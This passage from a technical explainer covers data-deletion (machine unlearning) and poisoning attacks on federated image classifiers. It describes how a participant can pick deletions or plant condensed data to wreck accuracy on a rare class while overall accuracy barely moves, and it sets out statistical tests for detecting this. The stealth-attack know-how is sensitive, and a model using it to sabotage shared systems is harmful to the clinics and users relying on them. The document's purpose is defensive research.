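Cianfarani and Cohen repeated the experiment with two approximate methods, Relabel and SCRUB. Relabel gives the forget set random labels and trains the existing model a little further. Its results were similar to those for retraining, and the updated Shapley ranking again did the most harm. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to behave like the original except on the forget set. With SCRUB, the fixed Shapley ranking caused no visible loss after 9,000 deletions, and updating it had a much smaller effect than with retraining. Accuracy rose after the first batch with both methods, probably because the model got some extra training. SCRUB may also have kept some of what it was supposed to remove, as Wu and colleagues' approximate method may have done.

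Other approximate methods make a small, well-chosen request far more dangerous. In one experiment, *Unlearn and Burn* tested gradient ascent on 3,000 random forget sets of each size, all drawn from valid training images, to find the most harmful ones. The worst set of ten images raised the error on the remaining training data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. Ten images are only 0.02% of CIFAR-10's training set, far too few for their absence to explain this, so the damage comes from the unlearning procedure.

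The same paper tested exact unlearning with 500 random forget sets of each size. The choice of images made only a slight difference, which grew with the size of the set. This is reassuring about accidental harm, but random sets are a weak test of a deliberate attack. In the class of 600, the chance that 100 random deletions include all of the subgroup of 40 is about one in $10^{34}$. The 500 random sets would almost certainly miss that choice, but a client that knows which scanner produced its images could find it immediately.

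Jasiorski and colleagues compared deleting 25 sevens from MNIST with deleting the 25 images that had the worst model outputs. When they retrained the model, the choice of images made little difference. They also tested influence unlearning, which estimates how the parameters would have differed without the deleted images and shifts them accordingly. With this method, average accuracy was 90.9% after deleting the sevens and 10.9% after deleting the images with the worst outputs. With a method that adds noise to the parameters, the averages were 84.3% and 82.4%.

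### Choosing deletions to cause particular mistakes

An attacker can also choose which samples to delete so that the model mislabels particular test images. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) developed two such attacks in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, where "selective forgetting" means unlearning.

In the static attack, the attacker submits all its requests at once. Whether to delete each sample is a yes-or-no choice, which is hard to optimise, so Zhao and colleagues replace it with a weight between 0 and 1. They adjust the weights to cause as much of the desired error as possible after unlearning, then delete the samples with weights of at least 0.5. On CIFAR-10, this made the model give the attacker's chosen wrong label in 74% to 82% of attempts with four approximate unlearning methods, compared with 4% to 10% for random deletions.

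They also tested SISA, which retrains the affected parts of a sharded model. The attack succeeded 67% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 13% for random deletions. This is the best evidence here that carefully chosen deletions can work against exact unlearning. Still, SISA trains each part on less data, so individual samples may matter more than in full retraining. On a dataset of health surveys, random deletions alone succeeded 47% of the time with SISA, which suggests that many of the targeted predictions were easy to change.

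Two other experiments are closer to the class-targeted attack. In the first, Zhao and colleagues deleted between 1% and 5% of CIFAR-10's training images, all from one class. If they used the full training set, 5% is half the class. Even so, random deletions had little effect, while optimised deletions worked better as their number grew. The unlearning methods were approximate, and the measure was again success on chosen test images, so the result can't be converted into a loss of class accuracy.

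The second experiment supports the subgroup model. Zhao and colleagues divided each class into clusters of similar images, then kept either 10% or 50% of the images in each cluster. Deleting the same number of images did more harm when only 10% had been kept, so a remaining near-copy of a deleted image evidently protects the model.

The attack could also affect groups of similar test images. When Zhao and colleagues extended one successful attack to the 50 test images most like its target, the model assigned the chosen wrong label to 85% of them. They used amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the parameter updates recorded when the model trained on the deleted samples.

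The sequential attack is less relevant to a client deleting its own samples, because the attacker owns no training data and instead tampers with a stream of other people's requests to add, delete or modify samples. For example, it can change a deletion into a slight alteration. The attacker uses a learned policy to choose which requests to attack. Over the course of 300 requests, the attack moved the model's parameters steadily closer to those of a version chosen by the attacker. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of parameters, not accuracy. A server that accepts only valid deletions from each sample's owner would block the tampering.

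### Contributing condensed data and then withdrawing it

An attacker can also make valuable samples rather than look for them in the data it already has. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a participant contributes a few unusually informative images and later asks the operator to unlearn them. The participant makes the images by dataset condensation, which adjusts synthetic images until their average features match those of a much larger set of real ones. The images have correct labels and do no harm in training.

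For CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues made ten images per class, or 0.2% of the training set. The model's accuracy was 89.52% before unlearning. The next table compares removing these images with removing ordinary ones.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after removing ordinary images | Accuracy after removing condensed images |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac | 86.01% | 10.25% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.39% | 69.79% |
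| First-order update | 89.30% | 67.36% |
| Second-order update | 89.58% | 57.51% |

The first-order and second-order methods both calculate a single correction to the parameters. The second-order method also accounts for the curvature of the loss.

For these results, the attacker knew the entire training set. An attacker who knew only 2% of it still lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points more than ordinary requests did with every method except amnesiac unlearning, where the gap was 77 points. Some attacks worked without any of the training data. Ma and colleagues made condensed images from plain handwritten digits and used them against a model trained on digits with photographic backgrounds. Removing 0.33% of the training set in this way lowered accuracy by 12 to 29 points more than removing ordinary images did.

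Retraining from scratch should make the attack harmless. Ma and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model without the condensed images, and its accuracy was 89.72%, slightly higher than that of the model trained with them. Under the subgroup model, this is because the condensed images summarise information from thousands of real images, which remain after the deletion. Approximate methods do damage because they also remove information that the model would have learned from the rest of the data.

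This attack isn't class-targeted in the sense used here, because the attacker plants synthetic data and accuracy falls in all classes. It could presumably focus on one class, but Ma and colleagues didn't try this. The attack would be hard to stop by inspecting the data. Five tools for finding poisoned samples caught none of the condensed images in CIFAR-10, and the attacker asks to delete exactly the data they contributed. Ma and colleagues suggest flagging samples that take an unusual amount of computation to unlearn and checking accuracy on a separate dataset after each deletion.

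### What a single client could know

The harm one client can do by choosing which samples to delete depends on what it knows. Cianfarani and Cohen distinguish between "collective" requesters, which know the full training set, and "individual" ones, which know only their own sample and the model. In their example, there are two equally common subgroups, and the requester can delete up to half the expected number of samples. The number of copies in each subgroup varies by chance, and about three quarters of the time at least one subgroup is small enough to delete completely. A collective requester knows which one, while an individual has to guess and succeeds only half the time. The collective requester therefore does 1.5 times as much damage on average.

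A requester may also be "adaptive", meaning that it watches how the model changes before choosing its next deletion. In one example with three subgroups, adapting raised the expected damage by an individual requester by about 6%. It gives no advantage to the best possible collective requester on a server that retrains, because that requester can work out the most harmful set from the start. The drop to 62.7% therefore didn't depend on watching the real server. Anyone with all the data and enough computing power could in principle simulate the same deletions and submit them in one request.

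A single client in a federation doesn't have all the data, and the experiments suggest that this matters a great deal. Cianfarani and Cohen tested an individual version of the Shapley ranking, calculated from a separate set of 25,000 images instead of the training set. Deleting by this ranking did less damage than deleting at random. They blame a noisy estimate and think the idea could work better in other settings. But a hospital with an unusual mix of patients would have to calculate its ranking from an even less representative sample.

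Two simpler rankings needed no knowledge of other people's samples. One started with the images that the model classified most confidently, and the other with those that a privacy attack could most easily identify as training data. Deleting images in either order left accuracy between 81.6% and 84%, close to the 83.2% for random deletion. Updating the rankings as the model changed made almost no difference.

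A client differs from both a lone individual and a collective requester because it may hold thousands of samples and, in ordinary federated learning, also receives the model's parameters. If the server unlearns by gradient ascent, a client that knows the server's settings can try different forget sets on its own copy of the model and submit the most harmful one. It can't do this if the server retrains, because it would need the other clients' data.

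The other clients' data also limit what an attacker can remove. *FedMUA* argues that deleting an attacker's own most influential samples is ineffective in federated learning, partly because the other clients also shape the model's predictions. Its attack therefore alters samples instead. The argument is convincing when several clients hold similar images, but it doesn't apply to a subgroup that only the attacker holds.

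Suppose one client holds all of the two small subgroups in the class of 600 and nothing else. These samples make up only 17% of the class, but the subgroup model predicts a loss of 8.3 points if they are deleted. If another client holds 400 of the 500 samples in the large subgroup, or 67% of the class, the model predicts no loss from deleting them. That deletion would still do harm by making the class rarer. The two-class formula puts this loss at 2 to 17 points, so an operator should estimate both effects.

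The first client wouldn't need to calculate anything to find its best targets. It might know from ordinary contact with the other members that it is the only one with a certain scanner, or the only one that treats children. But it could be wrong, and if another hospital has even a few similar images, the model may keep most of its accuracy on that subgroup. Jasiorski and colleagues suggest that ordinary deletion requests arriving at the same time could either strengthen or weaken an attack. They would strengthen this one if they happened to remove the last similar images held elsewhere.

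A client that doesn't know which of its samples are unique can delete everything it holds of the class. In the subgroup model, further deletions never reduce the error, so this does at least as much harm as deleting any smaller selection. An operator that retrains can therefore use the earlier test, leaving out all of one client's samples of the class, to get a good estimate of the most harm that client could do by deleting any of them. Real data include some mislabelled or misleading samples, and an attacker could do slightly more harm than this estimate by leaving those in. The estimate doesn't apply to approximate unlearning, where deleting ten well-chosen images can do far more damage than retraining without them would.

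## Why overall accuracy barely moves

When a client deletes its samples of one class, accuracy on that class may fall by tens of percentage points while the overall accuracy the operator reports falls by less than one. This is mostly because one class may make up only a small part of the test set, so its errors have little effect on the average.

### The weighted sum

Suppose the test set has $N$ samples, and $N_k$ of them belong to class $k$. The model labels $N_k\,\mathrm{Acc}_k$ of those correctly. Adding up the classes and dividing by $N$ gives

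$$\mathrm{Acc} = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathrm{Acc}_k, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{N_k}{N},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$ in the test set. If the server tests the original model $\theta$ and the retrained model $\theta'$ on the same test set, these frequencies stay the same. The fall in overall accuracy is then

$$\pi_c\big[\mathrm{Acc}_c(\theta)-\mathrm{Acc}_c(\theta')\big] + \sum_{k\neq c}\pi_k\big[\mathrm{Acc}_k(\theta)-\mathrm{Acc}_k(\theta')\big].$$

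The first term is the target class's drop in accuracy multiplied by how often the class appears. The second term covers all the other classes and is zero if their accuracy doesn't change. In that case, if all classes are equally common, overall accuracy falls as follows.

| Change in the target class | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Falls from 90% to zero | 9 points | 0.9 points |

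Real retraining gives similar numbers. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) retrained image classifiers without one class and measured accuracy separately for that class and for the rest. Accuracy on the deleted class was always 0%. The last column of the table below uses the weighted sum to combine their two figures into overall accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Classes | Deleted class, before | Other classes, before and after | Fall in overall accuracy |
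|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.42% | 94.74% → 94.83% | 9.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 10 | 92.14% | 92.68% → 93.45% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 100 | 78.93% | 78.52% → 78.30% | 1.0 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 200 | 64.52% | 63.49% → 63.32% | 0.5 points |

The same calculation works for part of a class. In the lamp experiment described earlier, lamps made up 1% of the test images, so their 62.9-point drop in accuracy should have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.63 points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.81 points, so accuracy on the other categories also fell slightly.

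### What the other classes gain back

Accuracy on the other classes often rises slightly, which offsets part of the target class's effect on overall accuracy. The original model mislabels some test samples from other classes as the target class. The retrained model predicts the target class less often, so it may classify some of those samples correctly.

Suppose the target class, one of ten equal classes, falls by 20 points while the other nine gain 0.5 points on average. Overall accuracy falls by

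$$0.1\times 20 - 0.9\times 0.5 = 1.55 \text{ points}$$

instead of 2. In a test set of 10,000 images, the model gets 200 more images of the target class wrong and 45 more of the others right.

This kind of gain can't exceed the fraction of the test set that belongs to other classes but wrongly had the target label. If the original model predicted the label about as often as the class occurs, these errors are about as common as missed samples of the class, and the limit is about $\pi_c\,(1-\mathrm{Acc}_c(\theta))$. For a class with 90% accuracy, in a test set of ten equally sized classes, that is 1 point. If accuracy on that class fell to zero, overall accuracy would therefore still fall by at least 8 points.

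The gain from corrected labels offsets more of the loss when the model already classifies the target class poorly. With 100 equally sized classes and 60% accuracy on the target, reducing that accuracy to zero lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points, and corrected labels could restore 0.4 of them. At 50% accuracy, the gain could cancel the loss completely.

An attacker can't count on the other classes improving. In the VGG19 row of the table, the other nine classes gained enough to add 0.69 points to overall accuracy, not far below the limit of about 0.79. It is unlikely that so many of the misassigned images went to their correct classes, so some of the gain probably had another cause, perhaps that choosing among nine labels is easier than among ten. With ResNet-18 on the same images, the gain was only 0.08 points, and on the two larger datasets the other classes got slightly worse.

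Any accuracy gain should go mostly to the classes that look most like the target. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model without automobiles, it labelled most automobile images as trucks. They also fitted a simple classifier to separate trucks from the other remaining classes using only the model's truck score, and it classified about 90% of automobile images as trucks. The retrained model can no longer mistake a truck for an automobile, so its accuracy on trucks should rise, even though many of the images it labels as trucks are now automobiles.

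Similar trade-offs happen without an attacker. Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, such as cropped ones, tends to raise average accuracy. But *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) reports that it can lower the accuracy of single classes by as much as 20% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper found that most of the affected classes are ambiguous, appear together in photographs or differ only in fine details, and that augmentation shifts the model towards one of two closely related classes. A 20-point loss in one of 1,000 equal classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.02 points, so a tiny improvement elsewhere would offset it.

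Overall accuracy gives every error the same weight, but in medicine some errors can be much more serious than others. In the skin-cancer example, missing 20 more cancers lowered overall accuracy by one point. If the retrained model also raised ten fewer false alarms, accuracy would fall by only half a point, but the clinics would still miss 20 more cancers.

### When the attack stays hidden

The attack stays hidden if overall accuracy falls by no more than $\tau$, the normal range set earlier. If the other classes gain no accuracy, the targeted class's accuracy can fall by at most $\tau/\pi_c$ without revealing the attack.

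| Target class's part of the test set | Example | Largest hidden fall, $\tau$ = 0.5 points | Largest hidden fall, $\tau$ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ten equal classes | 5 points | 10 points |
| 2% | The rare skin cancer | 25 points | 50 points |
| 1% | 100 equal classes | 50 points | Any |
| 0.1% | 1,000 equal classes | Any | Any |

Deleting a whole class is easy to notice when a system has few classes. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs a system with many classes, a rare target class, or only a partial drop in the class's accuracy. In the earlier example with ten equal classes, a client that deleted its 60% share of a class's data would probably lower that class's accuracy by 5 to 15 points and overall accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points, which an operator might or might not notice. A client that held all of the class's data could lower the class's accuracy much further, but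 overall accuracy would then fall by 8 to 10 points.

Rare classes are the best targets for the attacker. One client can easily hold most of a rare class's samples, deleting them leaves little data for the class, and the resulting errors hardly affect overall accuracy. A system with ten classes may therefore be at risk if one of them is much rarer than the rest.

A class's weight in overall accuracy is its share of the test set, which the operator can change. Adding 360 cancer images to the clinics' 2,000-image test set would raise the cancer's weight from 2% to 17%, and the same 50-point fall in its accuracy would then lower overall accuracy by 8.5 points. The weight can also shrink by accident. Suppose the test images come from the clinics, the specialist clinic supplied 36 of the 40 cancer images, and it withdraws those along with its training data. If the server compares the two models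 on the remaining 1,964 images, a 50-point fall adds two errors and lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points.

### Other summary figures

The unweighted mean of per-class accuracy gives every class the same weight, however rare it is in the test set, so it helps with rare classes. If the clinics' model distinguishes eight kinds of lesion, a 50-point fall in accuracy on the cancer lowers the unweighted mean by 6.25 points, compared with one point for overall accuracy. The unweighted mean doesn't help when there are many classes, since a 20-point fall in one of 100 classes lowers it by only 0.2 points. An average over clients has a similar weakness, because the fall doesn't affect the measured accuracy of clients with no test images of the target class.

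Unlike overall accuracy, worst-class accuracy falls to zero whenever any one class does, whether there are ten classes or 1,000. But a partial fall may not change it. If the worst class is already at 60%, another class can drop from 90% to 65% without changing the minimum.

The largest groups in a dataset dominate overall accuracy, so *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also measures accuracy on the worst-performing group. The paper tests defences that try to remove poisoned training data by discarding unusual samples. Such defences have a record of preserving overall accuracy, but they also discarded genuine samples from small groups, so the operator in effect deleted useful data by accident. In one case, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 55% to 41%.

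### Poisoning that hides in the same way

An attacker can also hide damage in a small part of the test set by adding bad data. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that targets a subpopulation, a group of similar samples, and tries to leave everything else unchanged. The attacker doesn't know the victim's training data or parameters, so it trains its own model on a separate dataset of the same kind. It then groups the samples that this model represents similarly, picks one group, and adds samples from it to the victim's training data with a wrong label. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, because the victim's model misclassifies ordinary inputs.

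They call the rise in error within the subpopulation target damage and the rise everywhere else collateral damage. The weighted sum combines the two. For CIFAR-10, they trained a large pretrained network on 25,000 images and added about one mislabelled image for each real one in the chosen cluster. The five worst-hit clusters averaged 61.6 points of target damage and 1.3 points of collateral damage. These clusters averaged 181 images, or 0.7% of the training set. If they were equally common in the test set, the target damage lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.4 points, and most of the overall drop came from collateral damage. Deleting a class may cause less collateral damage, since the other classes in the retraining table never lost more than 0.22 points on average.

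Jagielski and colleagues also had to balance harm against concealment. They tried between 50 and 400 clusters. They warn that with too few, the loss of overall accuracy may be noticeable, while with too many, each attack affects hardly any samples.

However, small groups are not always easy to poison. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on groups defined by labels such as age or the topic of a comment. The smallest groups lost only 4 points on average in a dataset of internet comments and 9 in a dataset of celebrity photographs. In a deletion attack, though, small size helps the attacker because one client is more likely to hold all of the group's samples.

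In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found that, for simple linear classifiers, a subpopulation is much easier to attack when a model that gets it wrong fits the clean data almost as well as the normal model does. This may also matter for class-targeted deletion, which creates this condition by removing the samples that such a model would get wrong.

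### The impossibility result

Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for some learning methods, no defence against subpopulation poisoning can work. They assume that the data fall into $k$ separate subpopulations, that the learner can identify which one each sample belongs to, and that there are only two labels. The learner gives each subpopulation a single label based only on the training labels within it, a property they call local dependence. It also minimises its training errors, so it gives each subpopulation its majority label.

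If $n$ training samples are divided into $k$ subpopulations, the smallest has at most $n/k$ samples. The attacker adds a copy of each of these with the opposite label. Strictly, this only produces a tie, which one more copy would break in the attacker's favour. The learner cannot identify the true labels from the data. The theorem states that an attack of at most $n/k$ samples leaves the learner with less than an even chance of returning its original classifier. Often far fewer are enough. With 1,000 samples in five subpopulations, the general bound is 200, but if the smallest makes up 1% of the population, 20 will suffice more than 99% of the time.

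Gupta and colleagues extend the result to subpopulations of any size, for an attacker who flips existing labels. Their proof also requires complete local dependence, which holds for some simple methods, such as labelling a sample by its nearest neighbours, but is a conjecture for neural networks in general. The conjecture is consistent with their finding that poisoning usually does more damage to larger models, which can memorise more.

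Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge limits to the theorem. Some subpopulations resisted their attacks, and none fell to 0% accuracy even with two poisoned samples for every real one. The theorem also covers only automatic defences with no human input. The researchers suggest that a carefully annotated validation set might expose the attack if the operator knows which subpopulations to check.

Automatic defences against data poisoning were unreliable in tests. One method repeatedly discards the training samples that the model fits worst. On a set of face photographs, it eliminated 48 points of damage to one targeted subpopulation, but damage to another rose from 24 points to 26. Another method found every poisoned photograph but discarded a quarter of the training set along with them. A class-targeted deletion attack adds no poisoned samples for such a filter to discard, and the filter could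 do further harm by removing the few remaining samples of the class. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that one method for spotting hard-to-learn samples flagged 98.5% of the poisoned images and 94.6% of the smallest genuine group, but only 5% of the large groups.

### Does it carry over to deletion?

Part of the result also holds in the subgroup model of Cianfarani and Cohen, which has no wrong labels. There, the learner has to guess a subgroup's label once all of that subgroup's samples are deleted. The smallest subgroup again has at most $n/k$ samples, so deleting that many is always enough to force a guess. This doesn't require local dependence, because the subgroups' labels are independent of one another.

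Wrong labels make poisoning and deletion attacks more alike. Suppose a subpopulation has $a$ correctly labelled training samples and a smaller number, $b$, with the wrong label. To make the wrong label the majority, a poisoner has to add $a-b+1$ wrongly labelled samples, and a deleter has to remove the same number of correctly labelled ones. With 60 correct and 40 wrong, each needs 21 samples. A client may therefore be able to attack a badly labelled subpopulation without deleting all of it.

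The main difference is that a poisoner can add samples to any subpopulation, whereas a client can only delete data it contributed. A clinic with no images of the rare cancer could poison that class but couldn't attack it by deletion. The theorem guarantees that a small enough damaging set exists, but not that any one client holds it.

The theorem does not rule out detecting a deletion attack either. It limits what a learner can do with the training data alone, but the server also has the original model and usually a labelled test set. The test labels already provide the annotation that Jagielski and colleagues recommend for an entire class, but someone would have to add labels for a subgroup within a class, such as images from one scanner.

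No test of the retrained model can show why the client asked for the deletion. Whether an honest client or an attacker deletes a given set of samples, the server retrains on the same remaining data, which produces the same distribution of models.

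## Testing the retrained model class by class

Testing the retrained model one class at a time can show whether a deletion harmed a class. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a review of defences for federated learning, calls overall accuracy misleading and recommends reporting accuracy for each class too, especially when some classes are much larger than others. Per-class accuracy is easy to calculate, but a real fall is hard to tell from noise because each class has few test images and its accuracy changes a little every time the server retrains.

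### The procedure

1. Before any deletion request arrives, fix a test set with labels for every class. Avoid relying on one client for most of a class's test images, since it may withdraw them along with its training data.
2. Run the current model on the test set and record each class's accuracy. Save the prediction for every image as well, so that a later comparison doesn't depend on keeping the old model.
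3. Retrain without the forget set, changing nothing else.
4. Run the new model on the same images and calculate how far each class's accuracy has moved.
5. Flag the classes that fell by more than chance would explain, using a threshold that allows for the number of classes.
6. For each flagged class, use the confusion matrix (a table of true labels against predicted ones) to find out where the lost images went.

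If the server uses approximate unlearning, it should repeat the test after its next full retraining. In *FedCARE*'s comparison of methods, one called NoT left 54.10% accuracy on a class that every client had deleted. A class can therefore pass the test after the unlearning request but lose its accuracy months later, when a routine full retraining removes the deleted data's remaining influence.

### How large a fall the test can find

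Suppose a system has 100 classes with 100 test images each, and one class falls from 90% to 70%. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}+\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 points. The fall is therefore about 3.65 standard errors.

For a single class, the usual two-sided threshold is 1.96 standard errors, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Across 100 classes, it would flag about five unharmed ones after every retraining. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of classes. That raises the threshold to about 3.5 standard errors, which the 20-point fall only just exceeds. A fall from 90% to 80% is 2.0 standard errors, so the corrected test misses it.

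These results assume that the measured accuracies equal the true ones. Because measured accuracies vary, the test would catch a true fall to 70% only about 57% of the time, and a true fall to 80% about 7% of the time. The next table gives the number of test images per class needed to catch a fall from 90% four times out of five.

| True accuracy after the deletion | Images per class, 10 classes | Images per class, 100 classes |
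|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 140 |
| 80% | 330 | 470 |
| 85% | 1,160 | 1,630 |

Overall accuracy is far less sensitive. The fall to 70% lowers it by only 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of a single measurement (0.3 points with 10,000 test images and 90% overall accuracy).

Testing fewer classes also helps. An operator could choose a few critical classes in advance, test only those, and correct for that smaller number of tests. If the server already knows which class the client deleted, it can test that class alone, and the fall to 80% is then just large enough to pass the threshold of 1.96.

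### Comparing the two models image by image

The calculation above ignores that both models classify the same images. Some images are hard for any model and others are easy for all of them, so both models get the same result on most images. McNemar's test uses only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Here is an example for a class whose accuracy falls from 90% to 75%.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
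|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 74 | 16 |
| **Old model wrong** | 1 | 9 |

The new model lost 16 images and gained one. If the deletion had made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{16-1}{\sqrt{17}} \approx 3.6.$$

This passes the threshold for 100 classes, whereas the unpaired calculation gives 2.8, which is too low to detect the fall. With so few changed images, it is safer to use the exact coin-toss probability, which is 0.00027 and still below the corrected limit of 0.0005.

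The paired test works better the more errors the two models share, and real models share a lot. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ImageNet classifiers that were about 76.6% accurate. Two models trained with different random seeds gave different labels to 14.9% of the test images. If their errors had been unrelated, one model would have been right and the other wrong on about 36% of the images.

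Pairing can't make up for a very small test set. With 100 classes, the exact test needs at least 12 losses to flag a class, even if there are no gains. It would therefore miss a ten-point fall on 100 images unless the operator were testing fewer classes.

### Where the lost images went

The rows of a confusion matrix are the true classes, and the columns are the labels the model assigned. The table below gives invented figures for the six clinics' test set before and after the specialist's deletion, with the other lesions combined into two groups.

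| True class | Labelled cancer | Labelled mole | Labelled other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (40) | 30 → 10 | 7 → 26 | 3 → 4 |
| Mole (1,200) | 18 → 5 | 1,140 → 1,153 | 42 → 42 |
| Other (760) | 6 → 2 | 38 → 39 | 716 → 719 |

In the cancer row, 19 of the 20 newly missed cancers are now labelled as moles. For a clinic, that is probably much worse than mistaking one cancer for another. In the cancer column, false alarms fell from 24 to 7.

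When a class becomes rarer in training, the model should label fewer of its images correctly and also raise fewer false alarms for it. A model that had become worse at telling lesions apart would also miss more cancers, but it would probably raise more false alarms. If someone had poisoned the data with wrong labels, the model should assign the missed images to the label the poisoner chose, even if another class looked more similar.

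### Variation between training runs

Retraining on the same data also changes class accuracies, because training starts from random parameters and takes the samples in random order. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained several networks 16 times each without changing the data or settings. The gaps they report between the best and worst runs are the largest they found across all classes and several versions of the software.

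| Network and dataset | Largest gap in overall accuracy | Largest gap in one class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 points | 11.9 points |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 2.8 points | 50.0 points |
| LeNet1, MNIST | 10.8 points | 99.6 points |

The 50-point gap is less alarming than it looks, because it is the largest among 100 classes and comes from a class with only 22 test images. For that class, "bee", the best run got 16 images right and the worst got five.

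The LeNet1 result is more worrying, because each digit had roughly 250 test images. One run in 16 failed almost completely on a single digit. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%, about the gap that losing one of the ten digits would cause. An operator who retrained only once and got that run could easily mistake it for the deletion of a whole class. Some runs of LeNet4 and LeNet5, larger but still small networks, also failed completely on a digit. The much larger networks in the table had no such failures, but a second retraining is an easy precaution.

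Class accuracy can vary between training runs even when the random seed is fixed, because graphics processors add numbers in an unpredictable order and the small rounding differences grow during training. Pham and colleagues trained with fixed seeds and found that accuracy on 21 test images of the CIFAR-100 class "camel" ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%.

Standard deviations are a better guide than extremes. Zhuang and colleagues found that the accuracy of ResNet-18's most variable class had 4 times the standard deviation of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100, which works out to about 0.7 points and nearly 6 points. Much of the difference is probably because CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 1,000.

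Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, offers a simple explanation for variation of this kind. After training a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, Jordan found that each test image behaves much like a separate biased coin. A run gets image $i$ wrong with probability $\varepsilon_i$, and an error on one image says almost nothing about errors on the others. Applied to a class with $n_c$ test images, this gives a variance of

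$$\frac{1}{n_c^2}\sum_{i \in c}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the whole test set, and the actual figure was 0.149. For a typical CIFAR-10 class, the formula gives about 0.46 points, which is reasonably consistent with 0.7 for the most variable class.

If results on different images vary independently between training runs, then between two runs on the same data, any given image is as likely to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. McNemar's test assumes this, so its false-alarm rate already accounts for variation from the random seed.

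However, the coin model sometimes underestimates how much accuracy varies between runs. When Jordan stopped training after four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points instead of the predicted 0.22. The models' underlying accuracy also varied more between runs when the test images were unlike the training data. A federation can therefore expect more false alarms if it stops training early, tests on images from a hospital that never took part, or uses a network that sometimes fails on a whole class, as LeNet1 did.

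The safest approach is to train several models with the forget set and several without it, then compare each class's average accuracy. Suppose a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. With one model of each kind, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a ten-point fall is only 2.4 standard errors. With 11 of each, the standard error is 1.3 points and the same fall is 7.8 standard errors. The threshold for 100 classes rises to about 4.1 because the operator has to estimate the standard deviation from 22 runs, but the fall is still well above it.

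In *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) tested approximate methods using eleven training seeds. They warn against training one model and repeating only the unlearning step. Some methods give the same result every time from the same starting model, so they seem perfectly stable, but their results vary a great deal when the starting model changes.

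Averaging over models trained with many seeds gives a precise accuracy for those 100 test images, but another 100 might give a different figure, so extra seeds don't replace extra test images. The average also describes the effect of the deletion in general rather than for any one model, so the operator should still run the paired test on the model it plans to deploy.

### Comparing with random deletions

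Any deletion of the same size could lower the class's accuracy. To check, the server can retrain after random deletions of that size and compare the results with the model retrained for the actual request. It should draw the random samples from the client that made the request, so that the client's weight in the average changes by the same amount. If the specialist clinic deleted 360 of its 5,000 images at random, about 26 of them would show the cancer. Any extra loss of accuracy from the real request must then come from the clinic's choice of images.

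This comparison can also account for the number of classes. If the server retrains a model for each of 19 random deletions, it has 20 retrained models, including the one for the request.

1. For each class, calculate the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy over all 20 models.
2. For each model, find the class that is furthest below its mean, measured in standard deviations.
3. Flag the request if its model has the largest such shortfall of the 20.

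If the request were no different from a random deletion, this would happen 5% of the time. That false-alarm rate covers all the classes together, whether there are ten or 1,000.

The main drawback is how long the retraining takes. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026), eight successive retrainings on CIFAR-10, each after 1,000 more deletions, took 9,854 seconds in total. At about 20 minutes each, 19 controls would take six and a half hours to train. A federation would need longer, and every client would have to take part again. The federation could save time by training a set of controls in advance and reusing them for requests of similar size. This seems reasonable for small requests, since Jasiorski and colleagues found that even a random 30% deletion hardly changed accuracy.

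A model can fail the comparison without having been attacked. Cianfarani and Cohen point out that real deletion requests will depend on people's wishes, characteristics and social circles. In one of their examples, a guild of romance authors votes to withdraw all its members' books. A deletion like that could harm one class far more than a random deletion would, even if nobody intended to damage the model.

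### Rare classes

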